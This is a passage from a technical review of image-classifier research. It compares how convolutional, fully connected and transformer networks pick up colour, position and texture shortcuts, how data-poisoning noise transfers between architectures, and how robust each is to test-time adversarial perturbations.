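Position must also survive global average pooling, which replaces each feature map with its mean. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) showed how it can in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*. They placed a CIFAR-10 image in one cell of a black grid and trained a modified ResNet-18 to identify the cell. The last layer had one feature map per cell, and the network predicted the cell whose map had the highest average. It was 100% accurate on 3 by 3, 5 by 5 and 7 by 7 grids.

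Averaging removes the location of a response within a feature map, but a map can respond strongly only when the image is in a certain region, so position is coded by which feature channel is active. When Islam and colleagues randomly shuffled the feature channels before the final layer, accuracy at identifying position fell to 78.8% on the smallest grid and 21.4% on the largest. Shuffling did less harm to object recognition, where accuracy fell from 82.6% to 73.6% on the smallest grid.

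The network also scored 100% with padding that mirrors or repeats the values at the edge, so the padding does not have to be zeros. Strides can also reveal position, as can the border, which cuts off the response to anything near it. The network in these experiments was trained specifically to report position, so the results show that a CNN can learn to do this, not that it normally does. Training a classifier on images with a positional shortcut similarly rewards it for using position, since position predicts the label.

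CNNs can therefore learn both colour and position, but they learn position less directly. This would explain why they resisted the white patch better than MLPs did but were not immune to it.

### Texture cues in newer models

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* that a cue's reliability matters more than whether the network is convolutional. They varied the probability $p$ that a texture matched the label, then tested networks on images whose object and texture belonged to different classes.

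Across two tasks, neither CNNs nor attention-based networks were consistently less reliant on texture. In a task with simple shapes, a small CNN followed the texture on 87.9% of images where texture and shape conflicted, and a small vision transformer did so on 93.7%. In a task with handwritten digits, the CNN relied on texture more. After early training with perfectly reliable textures and one further pass through texture-biased data, it recognised only 3.2% of digits with conflicting textures, compared with 48.0% for a small attention-based network.

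Park and colleagues also laid a texture for each class over CIFAR-10 photographs. They fitted one linear classifier to raw pixels and one to the fixed outputs of each of six trained networks, including CNNs, a vision transformer and DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels. Averaged over the seven classifiers, accuracy on conflicting images was 56.9% when the texture matched the label only at chance, 44.9% at $p=0.75$ and 11.4% at $p=1$. Most of the drop came between $p=0.75$ and $p=1$, as the last images whose texture did not match their label disappeared. Such exceptions also matter in Barsbey and colleagues' account, but here they help without any change in the learning rate.

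The effect of training with unreliable textures lasted only while the textures stayed unreliable. A small CNN and a ResNet-18 that began training with unreliable textures averaged 30.5% accuracy on conflicting images. Their accuracy fell to 4.7% after one pass through data with highly reliable textures, and to zero after 48 passes.

### Visible cues and faint noise

Fully connected networks readily learn visible colour cues, but Liu and colleagues reported that colour noise generated using CNNs does not harm these fully connected networks. At least three differences between the experiments could explain this discrepancy.

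The first difference is the size of the cue. In Coloured MNIST and the coloured dSprites, a bright pixel can differ between classes by the full range of a channel, about 32 times the usual bound of 8. The backgrounds are black, so no other colour obscures the cue, whereas a photograph's own colours can mask a faint tint. Strength matters for textures too. When Park and colleagues reduced the strength of their texture overlay from 0.50 to 0.15, the share of conflicting images classified by texture at $p=1$ fell from 90.3% to 60.3%. If this strength is the overlay's share of the blended image, a channel value can still change by up to 38 at the weakest setting.

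Weaker cues are harder for any network to learn, but CNNs do learn faint tints. The strength of the tint could therefore explain the difference only if fully connected networks need a stronger tint than CNNs. This is plausible, because a fully connected unit has to learn to compare the channels separately at each position. The experiments with bright colours cannot test this, because their cues are strong enough for both kinds of network to learn.

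Competing features should, if anything, make fully connected networks more vulnerable. In *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*, Wolnitza and Dellen (2019) gave such networks small black-and-white images with two valid cues: where scattered dots tended to fall, and a combination of plus signs and crosses. Learning the symbols alone took about 849 passes through the data, compared with 95 for the dots. Networks trained on both cues scored 96.17% on images with only dots and 33.26%, or chance, on images with only symbols. When the dots were misleading in 23% of the training images, the networks learned both cues and scored 85.01% on the symbols.

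So a fully connected network also relies on the cue it can learn fastest, and uses a harder one when the easy one is unreliable. Its low accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images shows that the objects are hard for it to learn, so it should readily rely on a tint if it could detect one. ResNet20 relied less exclusively on colour in Scimeca and colleagues' experiment, which fits the same reasoning because convolution makes shape and size easier to learn. Competition between cues therefore makes the apparent immunity of fully connected networks more puzzling.

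The remaining difference is how researchers make the cue. They choose planted cues without using any network and apply them consistently across a class, whereas they optimise error-minimising noise on a surrogate network. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, noise made on ResNet-18 worked best on ResNet-18 and left the other five networks between four and eight points more accurate. All six use convolution or attention, and a fully connected network differs from the surrogate even more than those five do. The noise might contain details that convolutional filters detect but a fully connected network does not, or its tint might vary too much between images to serve as a consistent cue.

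Researchers could separate these explanations by training a CNN and a fully connected network, with the same random cropping, on images with a uniform tint of 8, chosen for each class without a surrogate. None of the planted-cue experiments above includes this comparison. If the fully connected network learned the tint, the asymmetry would probably come from how the noise was optimised. If only the CNN learned it, convolution would have a real advantage in detecting faint colour.

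## Poisons made on one architecture and used on another

The belief that CNNs have a special weakness rests largely on one experiment in *Going Grayscale*. Liu and colleagues made error-minimising noise for CIFAR-10 with an MLP as surrogate, then trained an MLP and three CNNs on the perturbed images:

| Victim | Clean training data | MLP-made noise | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
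| MLP | 48.66% | 47.50% | 3% |
| ResNet-18 | 94.58% | 21.55% | 86% |
| DenseNet-121 | 95.19% | 15.84% | 93% |
| VGG-11 | 91.66% | 81.88% | 12% |

The last column follows from the other two. Guessing gives 10%, so an MLP that starts at 48.66% has about 39 points to lose before it is no better than guessing, while ResNet-18 has almost 85. Dividing the actual loss by the possible loss puts weak and strong networks on the same scale:

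$$\text{share lost} = \frac{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{poisoned}}}{A_{\text{clean}} - 10\%}$$

Liu and colleagues also tried the reverse, training an MLP on noise made with a CNN. They report that the noise does not work but give no accuracy. From these two results they conclude that CNNs are generally much more vulnerable than MLPs.

### Problems with the comparison

The MLP-made noise fails on the architecture it was made for, although a poison usually works best there. The optimisation stops only when the surrogate classifies more than 99% of the noisy images correctly, so the surrogate could evidently use the noise, but a new MLP with different starting weights did not. Hypocritical perturbations behave a little like this, since they lower the loss of one finished network but have little effect as a poison when a new network is trained. However, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 did learn to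 rely on the MLP-made noise, so it must contain a cue that carries over to new networks.

Random cropping and flipping might explain the difference, if the MLP's training included them. A CNN can recognise the noise's spatial patterns after they have moved a few pixels, whereas an MLP has to learn them separately at each position. The augmentation would then protect the MLP from its own noise, and the MLP might lose much more accuracy when trained without cropping or flipping.

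VGG-11 is also a problem for the conclusion. It shares filters across the image and adds up the colour channels just as ResNet-18 does, yet it lost only 12% of its above-chance accuracy, so convolution is not enough to make a network vulnerable to this noise. VGG-11 can still be poisoned by other means, since Liu and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 33.07% with grayscale noise made on ResNet-18.

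The MLP-made noise also damages ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 late in training, so stopping early avoids much of the damage. Early stopping hardly helps against CNN-made error-minimising noise. A CNN apparently learns a good deal about the objects before it learns the MLP-made patterns, but learns the CNN-made tint first. Liu and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of noise may work differently. If so, the table provides evidence about spatial noise that takes a while to learn, but little about colour.

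The MLP's accuracy is also low. At 48.66%, it is not much better than a linear classifier, which reaches about 40% on CIFAR-10 according to *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*. Fully connected networks can do better. In *Scaling MLPs*, Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023) got well over 90% on CIFAR-10 by first training much larger ones on millions of other images. Such a network would be a stronger victim, but the pretraining would introduce a new difference from a CNN trained from scratch. Without pretraining, the best option is to compare the share of accuracy each network loses, as above, and to test more than one MLP.

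### Fully connected networks that do lose accuracy

A paper from a few months earlier had already tested both kinds of victim, with a different result. Yuan and Wu (2021), in *Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, introduced NTGA, one of the 12 poisons in the grayscale comparison. NTGA aims directly at a high loss on clean images. It avoids retraining a network for every change to the noise by using infinitely wide networks, whose average predictions during training follow a formula:

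$$\bar f_t = K_{vn}\,K_{nn}^{-1}\left(I - e^{-\eta K_{nn} t}\right)Y$$

Here $Y$ holds the training labels, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $t$ is the number of training steps. The table $K_{nn}$ gives the network kernel's similarity between each pair of training images, and $K_{vn}$ gives its similarity between each held-out clean image and each training image. Both tables depend on the training images, so the method can compute how changing the noise affects the loss on the held-out images. It then moves the noise in the direction that raises this loss.

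The number $t$ sets the stage of training that the noise targets. The term in brackets describes a network that learns each pattern of similarity in the data at its own rate, dominant patterns first. With a small $t$, the noise has to interfere with what a network learns early. Yuan and Wu found that a small $t$ gives simple, smooth noise and a large $t$ gives finer noise, which agrees with Liu, Zhao and Larson's later tests of surrogates at different epochs.

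They made noise with two kernels. One stands for a five-layer fully connected network, and the other for a network with two convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. The victims included two fully connected networks of ordinary width, which differ in their nonlinear function: one uses an S-shaped function called erf and the other uses ReLU. With the usual bound of 8 on CIFAR-10, clean test accuracy was as follows:

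| Victim | Clean data | Fully connected kernel, t = 64 | Fully connected kernel, t = 4,096 | Convolutional kernel, t = 64 | Convolutional kernel, t = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, erf | 49.57% | 32.57% | 20.63% | 29.00% | 25.20% |
| Fully connected, ReLU | 54.55% | 36.42% | 25.95% | 33.05% | 30.06% |
| Small CNN | 78.12% | 44.84% | 36.05% | 42.28% | 48.19% |
| ResNet-18 | 91.92% | 36.53% | 39.68% | 34.92% | 52.51% |
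| DenseNet-121 | 92.71% | 42.59% | 47.36% | 40.02% | 59.57% |

Each figure is an average of five runs, with a standard deviation below 2 points. Fully connected networks clearly lose accuracy, whether the noise comes from a convolutional or a fully connected surrogate. The erf network starts at almost the same accuracy as Liu and colleagues' MLP, so a low starting accuracy does not make a network immune.

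Yuan and Wu's two baselines, DeepConfuse and Return Favor Attack, make the picture more interesting. Return Favor, a 2019 method, first trains a surrogate to do badly on clean validation images, then optimises the noise against that fixed surrogate. For all the poisons made with a convolutional surrogate, the shares of above-chance accuracy lost work out as follows:

| Victim | Return Favor | DeepConfuse | NTGA, t = 64 | NTGA, t = 4,096 |
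|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, erf | 21% | 43% | 52% | 62% |
| Fully connected, ReLU | 17% | 44% | 48% | 55% |
| Small CNN | 6% | 49% | 53% | 44% |
| ResNet-18 | 3% | 62% | 70% | 48% |
| DenseNet-121 | 3% | 46% | 64% | 40% |

The poison affects which architecture looks more vulnerable. With NTGA, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 lose the largest share of their accuracy at 64 steps, but the fully connected networks lose the largest share at 4,096. Return Favor noise, which is fine and high-frequency, barely lowers the accuracy of the large CNNs but removes about a fifth of the fully connected networks' above-chance accuracy. The Return Favor result is the opposite of the asymmetry that Liu and colleagues reported. It is consistent with the rotational-symmetry argument that a fully connected network should be able to use a fixed, fine pattern more easily than a tint.

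Yuan and Wu attribute the effect of $t$ to CNNs learning more efficiently from images, so that noise has to act sooner to affect them. This might also help explain why the MLP surrogate did not produce tints, since the same short periods of training would leave an MLP and a CNN at different stages of learning.

DeepConfuse is the poison most relevant to colour. Grayscale conversion almost completely undid it in Liu, Zhao and Larson's tests, so the noise they used worked mainly through colour. In Yuan and Wu's tests, fully connected networks lost about as large a share of their accuracy to DeepConfuse noise made with a CNN as DenseNet-121 did. This does not refute the idea that fully connected networks ignore CNN-made colour, because Yuan and Wu generated their own noise, which they describe as medium-frequency and which may have contained less tint.

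Colour cannot explain the MNIST results, because the digits are grayscale. Noise from the convolutional kernel at 64 steps left the small CNN with 15.64% accuracy but the two fully connected networks with only 4.63% and 2.86%. The noise bound was much looser, at 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and accuracy below the 10% expected from guessing means that the noise actively misled the networks. Still, the fully connected networks were more vulnerable than the CNN, even though the surrogate was convolutional.

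The large CNNs, unlike the erf network and the small CNN, were trained with data augmentation, learning-rate scheduling and a different loss function, so architecture is not the only thing that varies down the columns. Also, neither the convolutional kernel nor the small CNN has global average pooling, and Yuan and Wu point out that infinitely wide convolutional networks without it behave much like fully connected ones. The two surrogates are therefore more alike than they appear, which makes good transfer between them less surprising. The NTGA results refute the claim that fully connected networks resist poison in general, but the experiments didn't test poison made with a properly shift-invariant surrogate.

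### Consistency across images

NTGA works only if it optimises many images together. Yuan and Wu split the training set into blocks and computed the noise separately for each, using the fully connected kernel at 4,096 steps. With one image per block, the poison had no effect, and the erf network scored 49.20% and ResNet-18 scored 89.78%. With blocks of 100, they scored 37.02% and 80.34%, and with blocks of 1,000 they scored 22.84% and 49.61%.

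A poison's changes therefore need to be consistent from image to image. The fully connected network seems to need less consistency than ResNet-18. At blocks of 100, it had already lost 32% of its above-chance accuracy, while ResNet-18 had lost 14%. This counts against one explanation for Liu and colleagues' reverse result, that CNN-made tints vary too much between images for an MLP to use, although spatial noise and tints may differ in this respect.

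### A linear classifier on the poisoned images

Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, reviewed later work on NTGA and ran their own tests. NTGA is no longer among the strongest poisons for CNNs. A pretrained ResNet-50 reached 55.32% accuracy after training on NTGA images, compared with 30.76% for error-minimising noise and 40.21% for DeepConfuse. They also found that published rankings conflict. Yu and colleagues rank the error-maximising attack, which raises the loss of a fully trained surrogate, above NTGA, but a later comparison ranks it below.

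One of their experiments matters more for the question of architecture than for NTGA. Earlier tests of linear separability used the noise alone, which an exploiter never sees. Hapuarachchi and Xiong fitted a linear classifier to the poisoned photographs themselves. Its accuracy on the images it was fitted to was as follows:

| Training images | Accuracy of the fitted linear classifier |
|---|---|
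| Clean | 48.04% |
| Autoregressive | 48.75% |
| Error-maximising | 76.12% |
| Robust error-minimising | 77.82% |
| DeepConfuse | 98.99% |
| NTGA | 99.79% |
| Error-minimising | 99.98% |

A linear classifier, which is a fully connected network without hidden layers, learned a rule that correctly labels practically every photograph with error-minimising noise, despite the photographs' own colours. An MLP can represent any rule that a linear classifier can, so an inability to represent the shortcut does not explain why Liu and colleagues' MLP was protected.

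The MLP may still have failed to find the pattern in the noise during training. Hapuarachchi and Xiong used L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates the curvature of the loss and can fit directions in the data that ordinary gradient descent reaches slowly. They also kept the images in a fixed position. An MLP trained by gradient descent on randomly cropped images may learn other features first. Training a linear classifier and an MLP in the same way as the CNNs, on the same CNN-made noise, and reporting clean test accuracy for each would test this explanation.

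### Noise from a linear surrogate

If a linear classifier can read most poisons, it can perhaps also make them. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* does this in two stages. It first trains a linear classifier with weights $w$ on clean images. It then fixes the weights and optimises the noise $\delta$ of each image $x$ with label $y$ to reduce

$$\lambda\,L_{\text{CE}}(\delta w,\,y) + (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{KL}}\big((x-\delta)w,\ \text{uniform}\big)$$

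The first term is small when the classifier can predict the label from the noise alone. The second is small when the classifier is uncertain about $x - \delta$, the image with the noise subtracted, which is what the defender releases. The released noise pushes the surrogate's prediction away from the correct class, but a new network can just as easily learn the reversed rule, which associates that noise with the correct class.

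The weight $\lambda$ is 0.9, so the first term dominates. Its gradient with respect to the noise is

$$\sum_k \big(p_k - [k=y]\big)\,w_k$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that the classifier gives class $k$ on seeing the noise, and the bracket is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. The photograph does not appear in this formula. Two images of the same class thus get nearly the same instructions, and 30 steps are enough to carry every value from one end of its allowed range to the other. The method makes separate noise for each image in name, but the result should be close to class-wise noise. It has by construction the consistency that NTGA achieves only through large blocks.

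The resulting poison works on every CNN in the paper's tests. On CIFAR-10, with random cropping and flipping, clean test accuracy fell from 92.11% to 12.77% for ResNet-18, from 89.54% to 20.32% for ResNet-50, from 93.51% to 17.70% for DenseNet-121 and from 91.94% to 14.05% for MobileNet-V2. VGG-19, a deeper relative of VGG-11, fell from 90.61% to 15.22%. So VGG networks are not generally protected against noise from a surrogate with one weight per pixel, and VGG-11's resistance to the MLP-made noise probably has more to do with that particular noise than with the architecture.

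Removing the first term left ResNet-18 with 90.71% accuracy, and removing the second left it with 13.12%. The label cue therefore causes almost all of the accuracy loss. When the researchers added noise from random training images to clean test images, the poisoned ResNet-18 predicted the label that went with the noise 96.36% of the time.

This cue is not mainly a colour shift. ResNet-18 scored only 17.01% with grayscale conversion and 10.88% when the training procedure randomly shuffled the colour channels. With error-minimising noise, shuffling raised accuracy to 57.64%, as expected if a tint associated with "frog" appears in a different channel each time. The linear surrogate therefore produces a spatial poison, as Liu and colleagues' MLP did, but this one works under standard training without any help from convolution. Generating it for CIFAR-10 took 41 seconds, compared with about 27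 minutes for error-minimising noise on the same hardware.

*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* proposes that so simple a surrogate is enough because poisons make deep networks behave more like linear ones. The evidence is indirect. The paper measures how much accuracy a network loses when a one-step attack alters its test images, on the theory that such attacks exploit linearity. When half of the training images were poisoned by the linear method, a change of 1 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale lowered the network's accuracy by 44.4 points. The same change lowered accuracy by 28.0 points in a network trained only on the clean half.

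Other poisons had the same effect, but their ranking does not support the explanation very well. Autoregressive noise increased the loss of accuracy by 25.15 points, more than the 16.40 points for noise designed to be linear, even though a linear classifier can hardly detect autoregressive noise. The measure may reflect a general fragility in networks that have learned a shortcut, rather than linearity. A more direct test of linearity would compare each network's outputs with those of its best linear approximation.

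### Transfer between CNNs

Between one CNN and another, transfer is usually good. Liu and colleagues made grayscale noise with cropping and flipping on each of three CNNs and trained all three on the results. Without a grayscale filter, clean test accuracy was:

| Surrogate | ResNet-18 as victim | DenseNet-121 as victim | VGG-11 as victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 28.35% | 25.13% | 33.07% |
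| DenseNet-121 | 28.85% | 28.94% | 30.80% |
| VGG-11 | 11.47% | 14.28% | 14.50% |

The choice of surrogate matters more than whether it matches the victim. Noise made on VGG-11 was the strongest against all three networks, and ResNet-18 was a little more vulnerable to it than VGG-11 was. Differences of a few points are not meaningful here, because the same kind of noise on ResNet-18 had a standard deviation of more than 7 points over five runs. The gap between VGG-11 and the other two surrogates is larger than that.

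A newer poison transfers without planting an obvious label cue. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, try to make the classes overlap. The Bayes error is the error rate of the best possible classifier, which always chooses the most probable class:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\,1 - \max_c p(c\mid x)\,\big]$$

The method estimates $p(c\mid x)$ for an image by taking a weighted vote of the labels of all the other images, with more weight on similar ones. It measures similarity with ResNet-18 features, then adjusts the images within the bound of 8 to raise the estimated error. On CIFAR-10, the estimated error rose from 5.65% to 24.53%.

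Trained on these images, ResNet-18 scored 28.12%, ResNet-34 29.86%, VGG-19 18.14%, DenseNet-121 25.89% and MobileNet-V2 30.54%. The Bayes error depends only on the data, so a true increase should limit a fully connected network as much as a CNN. But the estimate depends on which images have similar features in ResNet-18. Two classes that overlap in those features may still be distinct in their pixels, and an MLP could separate them there.

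Overlap also does not seem to fully explain the networks' low accuracy. An error of 24.53% would leave the best classifier with about 75% accuracy on the altered images, but the networks reached only 18% to 31% on clean ones. The noise must also mislead them, perhaps because moving images towards other classes in ResNet-18's features works much like an attack on a trained surrogate. The word "provably" in the title applies to the rise in the estimate, while the transfer to other CNNs is an experimental result.

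Li, Cai and colleagues study transfer between datasets in *Versatile Transferable Unlearnable Example Generator* (2025). They argue that most methods tie their noise to one training set, so it loses much of its effect on new data or tasks. Their generator uses contrastive learning to make noise with the same label more similar and noise with different labels less similar, so the noise depends less on what the images show. This resembles the linear method, where the photograph has almost no influence on the noise. A cue that depends only on the label seems a sensible choice for a defender who knows neither the victim's architecture nor its other data.

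### From CNNs to vision transformers

Noise made on a CNN also harms vision transformers. Wu and colleagues compared error-minimising noise, made on ResNet-18, with the one-pixel shortcut. Under the error-minimising noise, the two compact transformers lost 77% and 78% of their above-chance accuracy. ResNet-18 lost 89% and the small CNN LeNet-5 lost 72%, so the transformers' losses were within the range of the CNNs' losses.

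Of the two, CCT starts with ordinary convolutional layers, while CVT cuts the image into separate patches, yet their losses were almost the same. CVT still shares the property of CNNs that matters for a tint, because it multiplies every patch by the same weights before self-attention begins. A uniform tint therefore changes the description of every patch by the same amount, just as it changes a filter's output equally at every position in a CNN.

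If sharing weights across positions makes a tint easy to learn, transformers should be vulnerable too, and the two small transformers tested were. This suggests that the weakness may come from weight sharing, which fully connected networks lack, rather than from convolution itself. The evidence is weak because both transformers were small, the tests used only one kind of noise, and neither test separated the noise's tint from its remaining spatial pattern.

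### Gradient alignment and simple surrogates

The most general account of why attacks transfer comes from Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*. It treats attacks at test time and poisoning in the same way, and the derivation is simplest at test time. Let $g$ be the gradient of the victim's loss with respect to the input, and $\hat g$ the surrogate's. For a small change $\delta$, the victim's loss rises by about $\delta\cdot g$. An attacker who sees only the surrogate and may make a change of length $\varepsilon$ will choose $\delta = \varepsilon\hat g/\|\hat g\|$, so the victim's loss rises by

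$$\Delta\ell \approx \varepsilon\,\frac{\hat g\cdot g}{\|\hat g\|} = \varepsilon\,\|g\|\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. Success depends on the size of the victim's gradient and on how well the gradients align. For poisoning, the loss is the victim's loss on clean validation data, and the gradient shows how that loss would change if the attacker altered a training point and the victim retrained.

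Demontis and colleagues add that the surrogate's loss should not change much when it trains on a different sample of the same data. Otherwise, the attacker may find a weak spot that exists only in that surrogate. Less complex models vary less in this way, so they tend to be better surrogates.

Gradient alignment alone cannot predict that noise made on an MLP harms CNNs but not the reverse, because the angle between two gradients is the same in both directions. The usual limit of 8 on the change to each value alters this slightly, since the best noise then follows only the signs of the surrogate's gradient. Suppose one network has the gradient (1, 1, 1, 1) over four pixels and another has (10, −1, −1, −1). Noise made on the first raises all four pixels, which has 7/13, or 54%, of the greatest possible effect on the second. Noise made on the second raises one pixel and lowers three, which reduces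 the first network's loss. One-way transfer is therefore possible even between two fixed gradients, but the account does not predict whether noise should transfer better from an MLP to a CNN or from a CNN to an MLP.

The remaining factors are the size of the victim's gradient and the stability of the surrogate. CNNs might have larger gradients, and MLPs might be simpler and more stable surrogates, which together would produce the reported pattern. But Demontis and colleagues warn against comparing complexity, gradient size and variance between different types of model, because these quantities depend on the learning algorithm. In their sense, an MLP with larger weights than another MLP is more complex, but comparing an MLP's complexity with a CNN's is undefined.

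The failure of MLP-made noise on MLPs is even harder to reconcile with the formula, which gives the greatest effect when surrogate and victim are identical, because then $\cos\theta = 1$. But error-minimising noise is designed to lower the training loss, with a rise in validation loss intended as a side effect, so its surrogate gradient is not the one in the formula.

NTGA does raise the validation loss, so it is a better test. If alignment matters, each kind of victim should do worst with a surrogate of its own kind. At the most harmful setting of $t$ for each kernel, the erf network's accuracy fell to 20.63% with the fully connected kernel and 25.20% with the convolutional one. The convolutional kernel did more harm to ResNet-18 (33.29% against 36.53%) and DenseNet-121 (37.79% against 42.59%). The small CNN contradicts the prediction, since its accuracy fell to 36.05% with the fully connected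 kernel and 40.52% with the convolutional one. Alignment seems to account for differences of a few points, while all the victims lose more than half of their above-chance accuracy with either kernel.

Yuan and Wu give a related reason for this broad transfer. They measured the curvature of the loss with respect to the training images and found that wider networks have a smoother loss. With an infinitely wide surrogate, the optimisation should therefore be less likely to end at a narrow peak that other networks do not share.

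Simple surrogates do not always work well, either. Yuan and Wu cite Demontis and colleagues, among others, for the finding that poisons made on linear models and similar methods do not transfer to deep networks, yet *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* makes its poisons on a linear model and they transfer to five deep networks. The two attacks differ in how much of the training data they can change. Demontis and colleagues let the attacker add only a small fraction of poisoned points to a clean training set, and a deep network can fit those points without changing much elsewhere. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* alters every image, so no clean examples contradict the shortcut. When 90% of the images had its noise and 10% were clean, ResNet-18 still reached 76.97% accuracy.

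## Perturbations at test time

Poisoning changes what a network learns. An attacker at test time changes only the input to a network that has finished learning.

A network can be vulnerable to data poisoning but not to test-time perturbations, or the reverse. However, if convolution makes networks unusually sensitive to small changes of any kind, CNNs should also be easier to fool at test time. Singla and colleagues, who proved that a shift-invariant linear classifier depends only on a signal's average, tested this prediction.

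### Dots and stripes

Both kinds of network were trained on the two images from the margin example, a white dot and a black dot on grey. The shortest change found that flipped a fully connected network's answer had a length of about 1. For a shift-invariant CNN, the length was only about $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of pixels. That is 0.031 for a 32 by 32 image and 0.0045 for a 224 by 224 image.

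If grey is 0 and the white dot is 1, erasing the dot is a change of length 1, and the images that fooled the fully connected network did look plain grey. For the CNN, only the sign of the pixels' sum matters. The white dot's sum is 1, so subtracting $1/d$ from every pixel brings it to zero, the decision boundary. The length of this change is

$$\sqrt{d\cdot\frac{1}{d^2}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}$$

A person still sees a white dot, but the CNN classifies it as black when the change is slightly larger. The change is a uniform offset, the one-channel counterpart of a colour shift.

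*Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (Benz, Ham and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar test with two classes, a vertical and a horizontal black stripe on grey. It compared a CNN, a fully connected network and a vision transformer, each with between 4.6 and 4.9 million weights. One attack needed a change of length 17.36 to fool the CNN, 25.39 to fool the fully connected network and 59.99 to fool the vision transformer. The perturbation for the CNN repeated the other class's stripe all over the image, while the fully connected network's had a single stripe in the centre. A CNN responds to a stripe anywhere, so an attacker can add evidence for the other class at every position.

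The gap is much smaller here. The fully connected network withstood a change about 1.5 times as large as the CNN did, or twice as large under a second attack, whereas the dot example predicts a factor of 224 at this image size. The stripes probably have the same area. If so, the two images have the same average and the CNN must be using orientation. The test uses only two images, so it illustrates a mechanism but can't show how common it is. Benz and colleagues call the link to shift invariance vague.

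### From digits to photographs

In their first experiments on real data, Singla and colleagues used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where fully connected networks do nearly as well as CNNs. The CNNs had one convolutional layer, circular padding and global average pooling, which makes them exactly shift-invariant. The fully connected networks had one to three hidden layers and gave a randomly shifted image the same label as the original only 16% to 21% of the time. The attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), changes an image in small steps that raise the network's loss, keeping the total change within a set bound. Accuracy on clean images was similar, but the fully connected networks lost less accuracy under attack, especially when the bound was large.

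A second MNIST experiment varied shift invariance within a single design. Each network had 1,000 filters of 28 by 28 pixels, the same size as the image. Without padding, each filter fits in only one position, so the network is equivalent to a fully connected one with 1,000 hidden units. Circular padding lets the same filters take more positions, which makes the network more invariant without adding weights or layers. The predicted label stayed the same after a random shift for 18.06% of images without padding, 38.40% with 20 pixels of padding and 97.80% with 28, but the more invariant networks were less robust to perturbations.

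This is the best evidence that invariance itself matters, because depth and the number of weights stay fixed. But it does not test the small local filters of an ordinary CNN, since every filter here covers the whole image.

The larger datasets gave the same ranking, but the comparisons were less controlled. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, ResNets were much more accurate than fully connected networks on clean images but less accurate under attack. On CIFAR-10, Singla and colleagues compared five ResNets with a sparse MLP and with AlexNet, an early CNN that ends in fully connected layers. AlexNet gave a shifted image the same label as the original 34.79% of the time, far less often than the ResNets did. AlexNet and the MLP were less accurate than the ResNets on clean images, but their accuracy fell more slowly as the attack grew stronger.

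AlexNet was also the exception on ImageNet, where it was the least shift-invariant of the standard CNNs and the most robust. Its predicted label stayed the same after a shift 78.11% of the time, compared with more than 85% for the others. AlexNet was more robust even than VGG networks without batch normalisation, a step that rescales values inside a network and that some researchers blame for adversarial weakness.

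### Accuracy, depth and other confounds

Differences in clean accuracy make these results hard to interpret. A network that ignored its input would never change its answer under attack, but it would be useless. Less accurate networks may resist attack because they use fewer of the faint details that help with classification. On SVHN the ResNets are more accurate before the attack and less accurate under it, so their initial accuracy cannot be the whole explanation, but it could be part of it. Depth is another confound, since AlexNet is much shallower than the networks it outperformed under attack. The two MNIST experiments avoid most of these problems, but they use only small grayscale images.

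Invariance doesn't always reduce robustness, either. Singla and colleagues built two artificial datasets of signals with 2,000 values each. In one, every class consisted of random vectors at right angles to one another. In the other, one class contained waves of odd frequencies and the other waves of even frequencies. The average length of change needed to fool each network was as follows:

| Signals | Vectors per class | Fully connected | CNN |
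|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50 | 0.113 | 0.033 |
| Random | 200 | 0.060 | 0.024 |
| Waves | 50 | 0.129 | 0.272 |
| Waves | 200 | 0.103 | 0.326 |

With waves, the CNN was two to three times as robust as the fully connected network. Singla and colleagues argue that shifting a random vector produces many new vectors, which fill the space between the classes. A shifted wave is only a mixture of the sine and cosine of the same frequency, which its class already contains, so shift invariance does not reduce robustness.

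The waves also show the limits of the theory about averages. Every wave averages to zero, so a shift-invariant linear classifier could not separate the two classes. But the CNN separated them more robustly than the fully connected network did, presumably by recognising each frequency as a texture.

More recent work on other symmetries supports the same conclusion. *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (Wang, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) adds rotation- and scale-equivariant layers to CNNs and reports better resistance to attack on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. The theory is less convincing than the experiments, because it proves only that the network's sensitivity is the same for every rotated copy of an image, not that it is low.

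Invariance protects against the transformation it is designed for. In *Alias-Free ViT* (2025), an attacker could shift each image by up to six pixels, choosing the most harmful shift. Transformers designed to be shift-invariant lost at most 2% of their original accuracy, while the ordinary versions lost 14% and 25%. The protection is narrow, however, and *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (2026) found that invariance mattered less when shifts also cropped or blurred the image. Robustness therefore has to be defined for a particular kind of change, and resistance to shifts is not evidence of resistance to added noise.

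### Transformers against CNNs

In 2021, several groups reported that vision transformers resist test-time attacks better than CNNs. Singla and colleagues suggested that this is because transformers are less shift invariant, but the difference was small. Two transformers predicted the same label after a shift 83.51% and 78.06% of the time, compared with 87.23% and 88.31% for two ResNets.

Benz and colleagues found the same ranking with PGD on ImageNet models. With changes of at most 0.3 on the 0 to 255 scale, the attack succeeded on 63.6% of images for the transformer ViT-B/16 and 86.3% for ResNet-50. With changes of up to 3, less than half the usual limit in poisoning experiments, it succeeded at least 99% of the time on every network tested. The transformers' advantage is therefore limited to changes far smaller than those used in poisoning.

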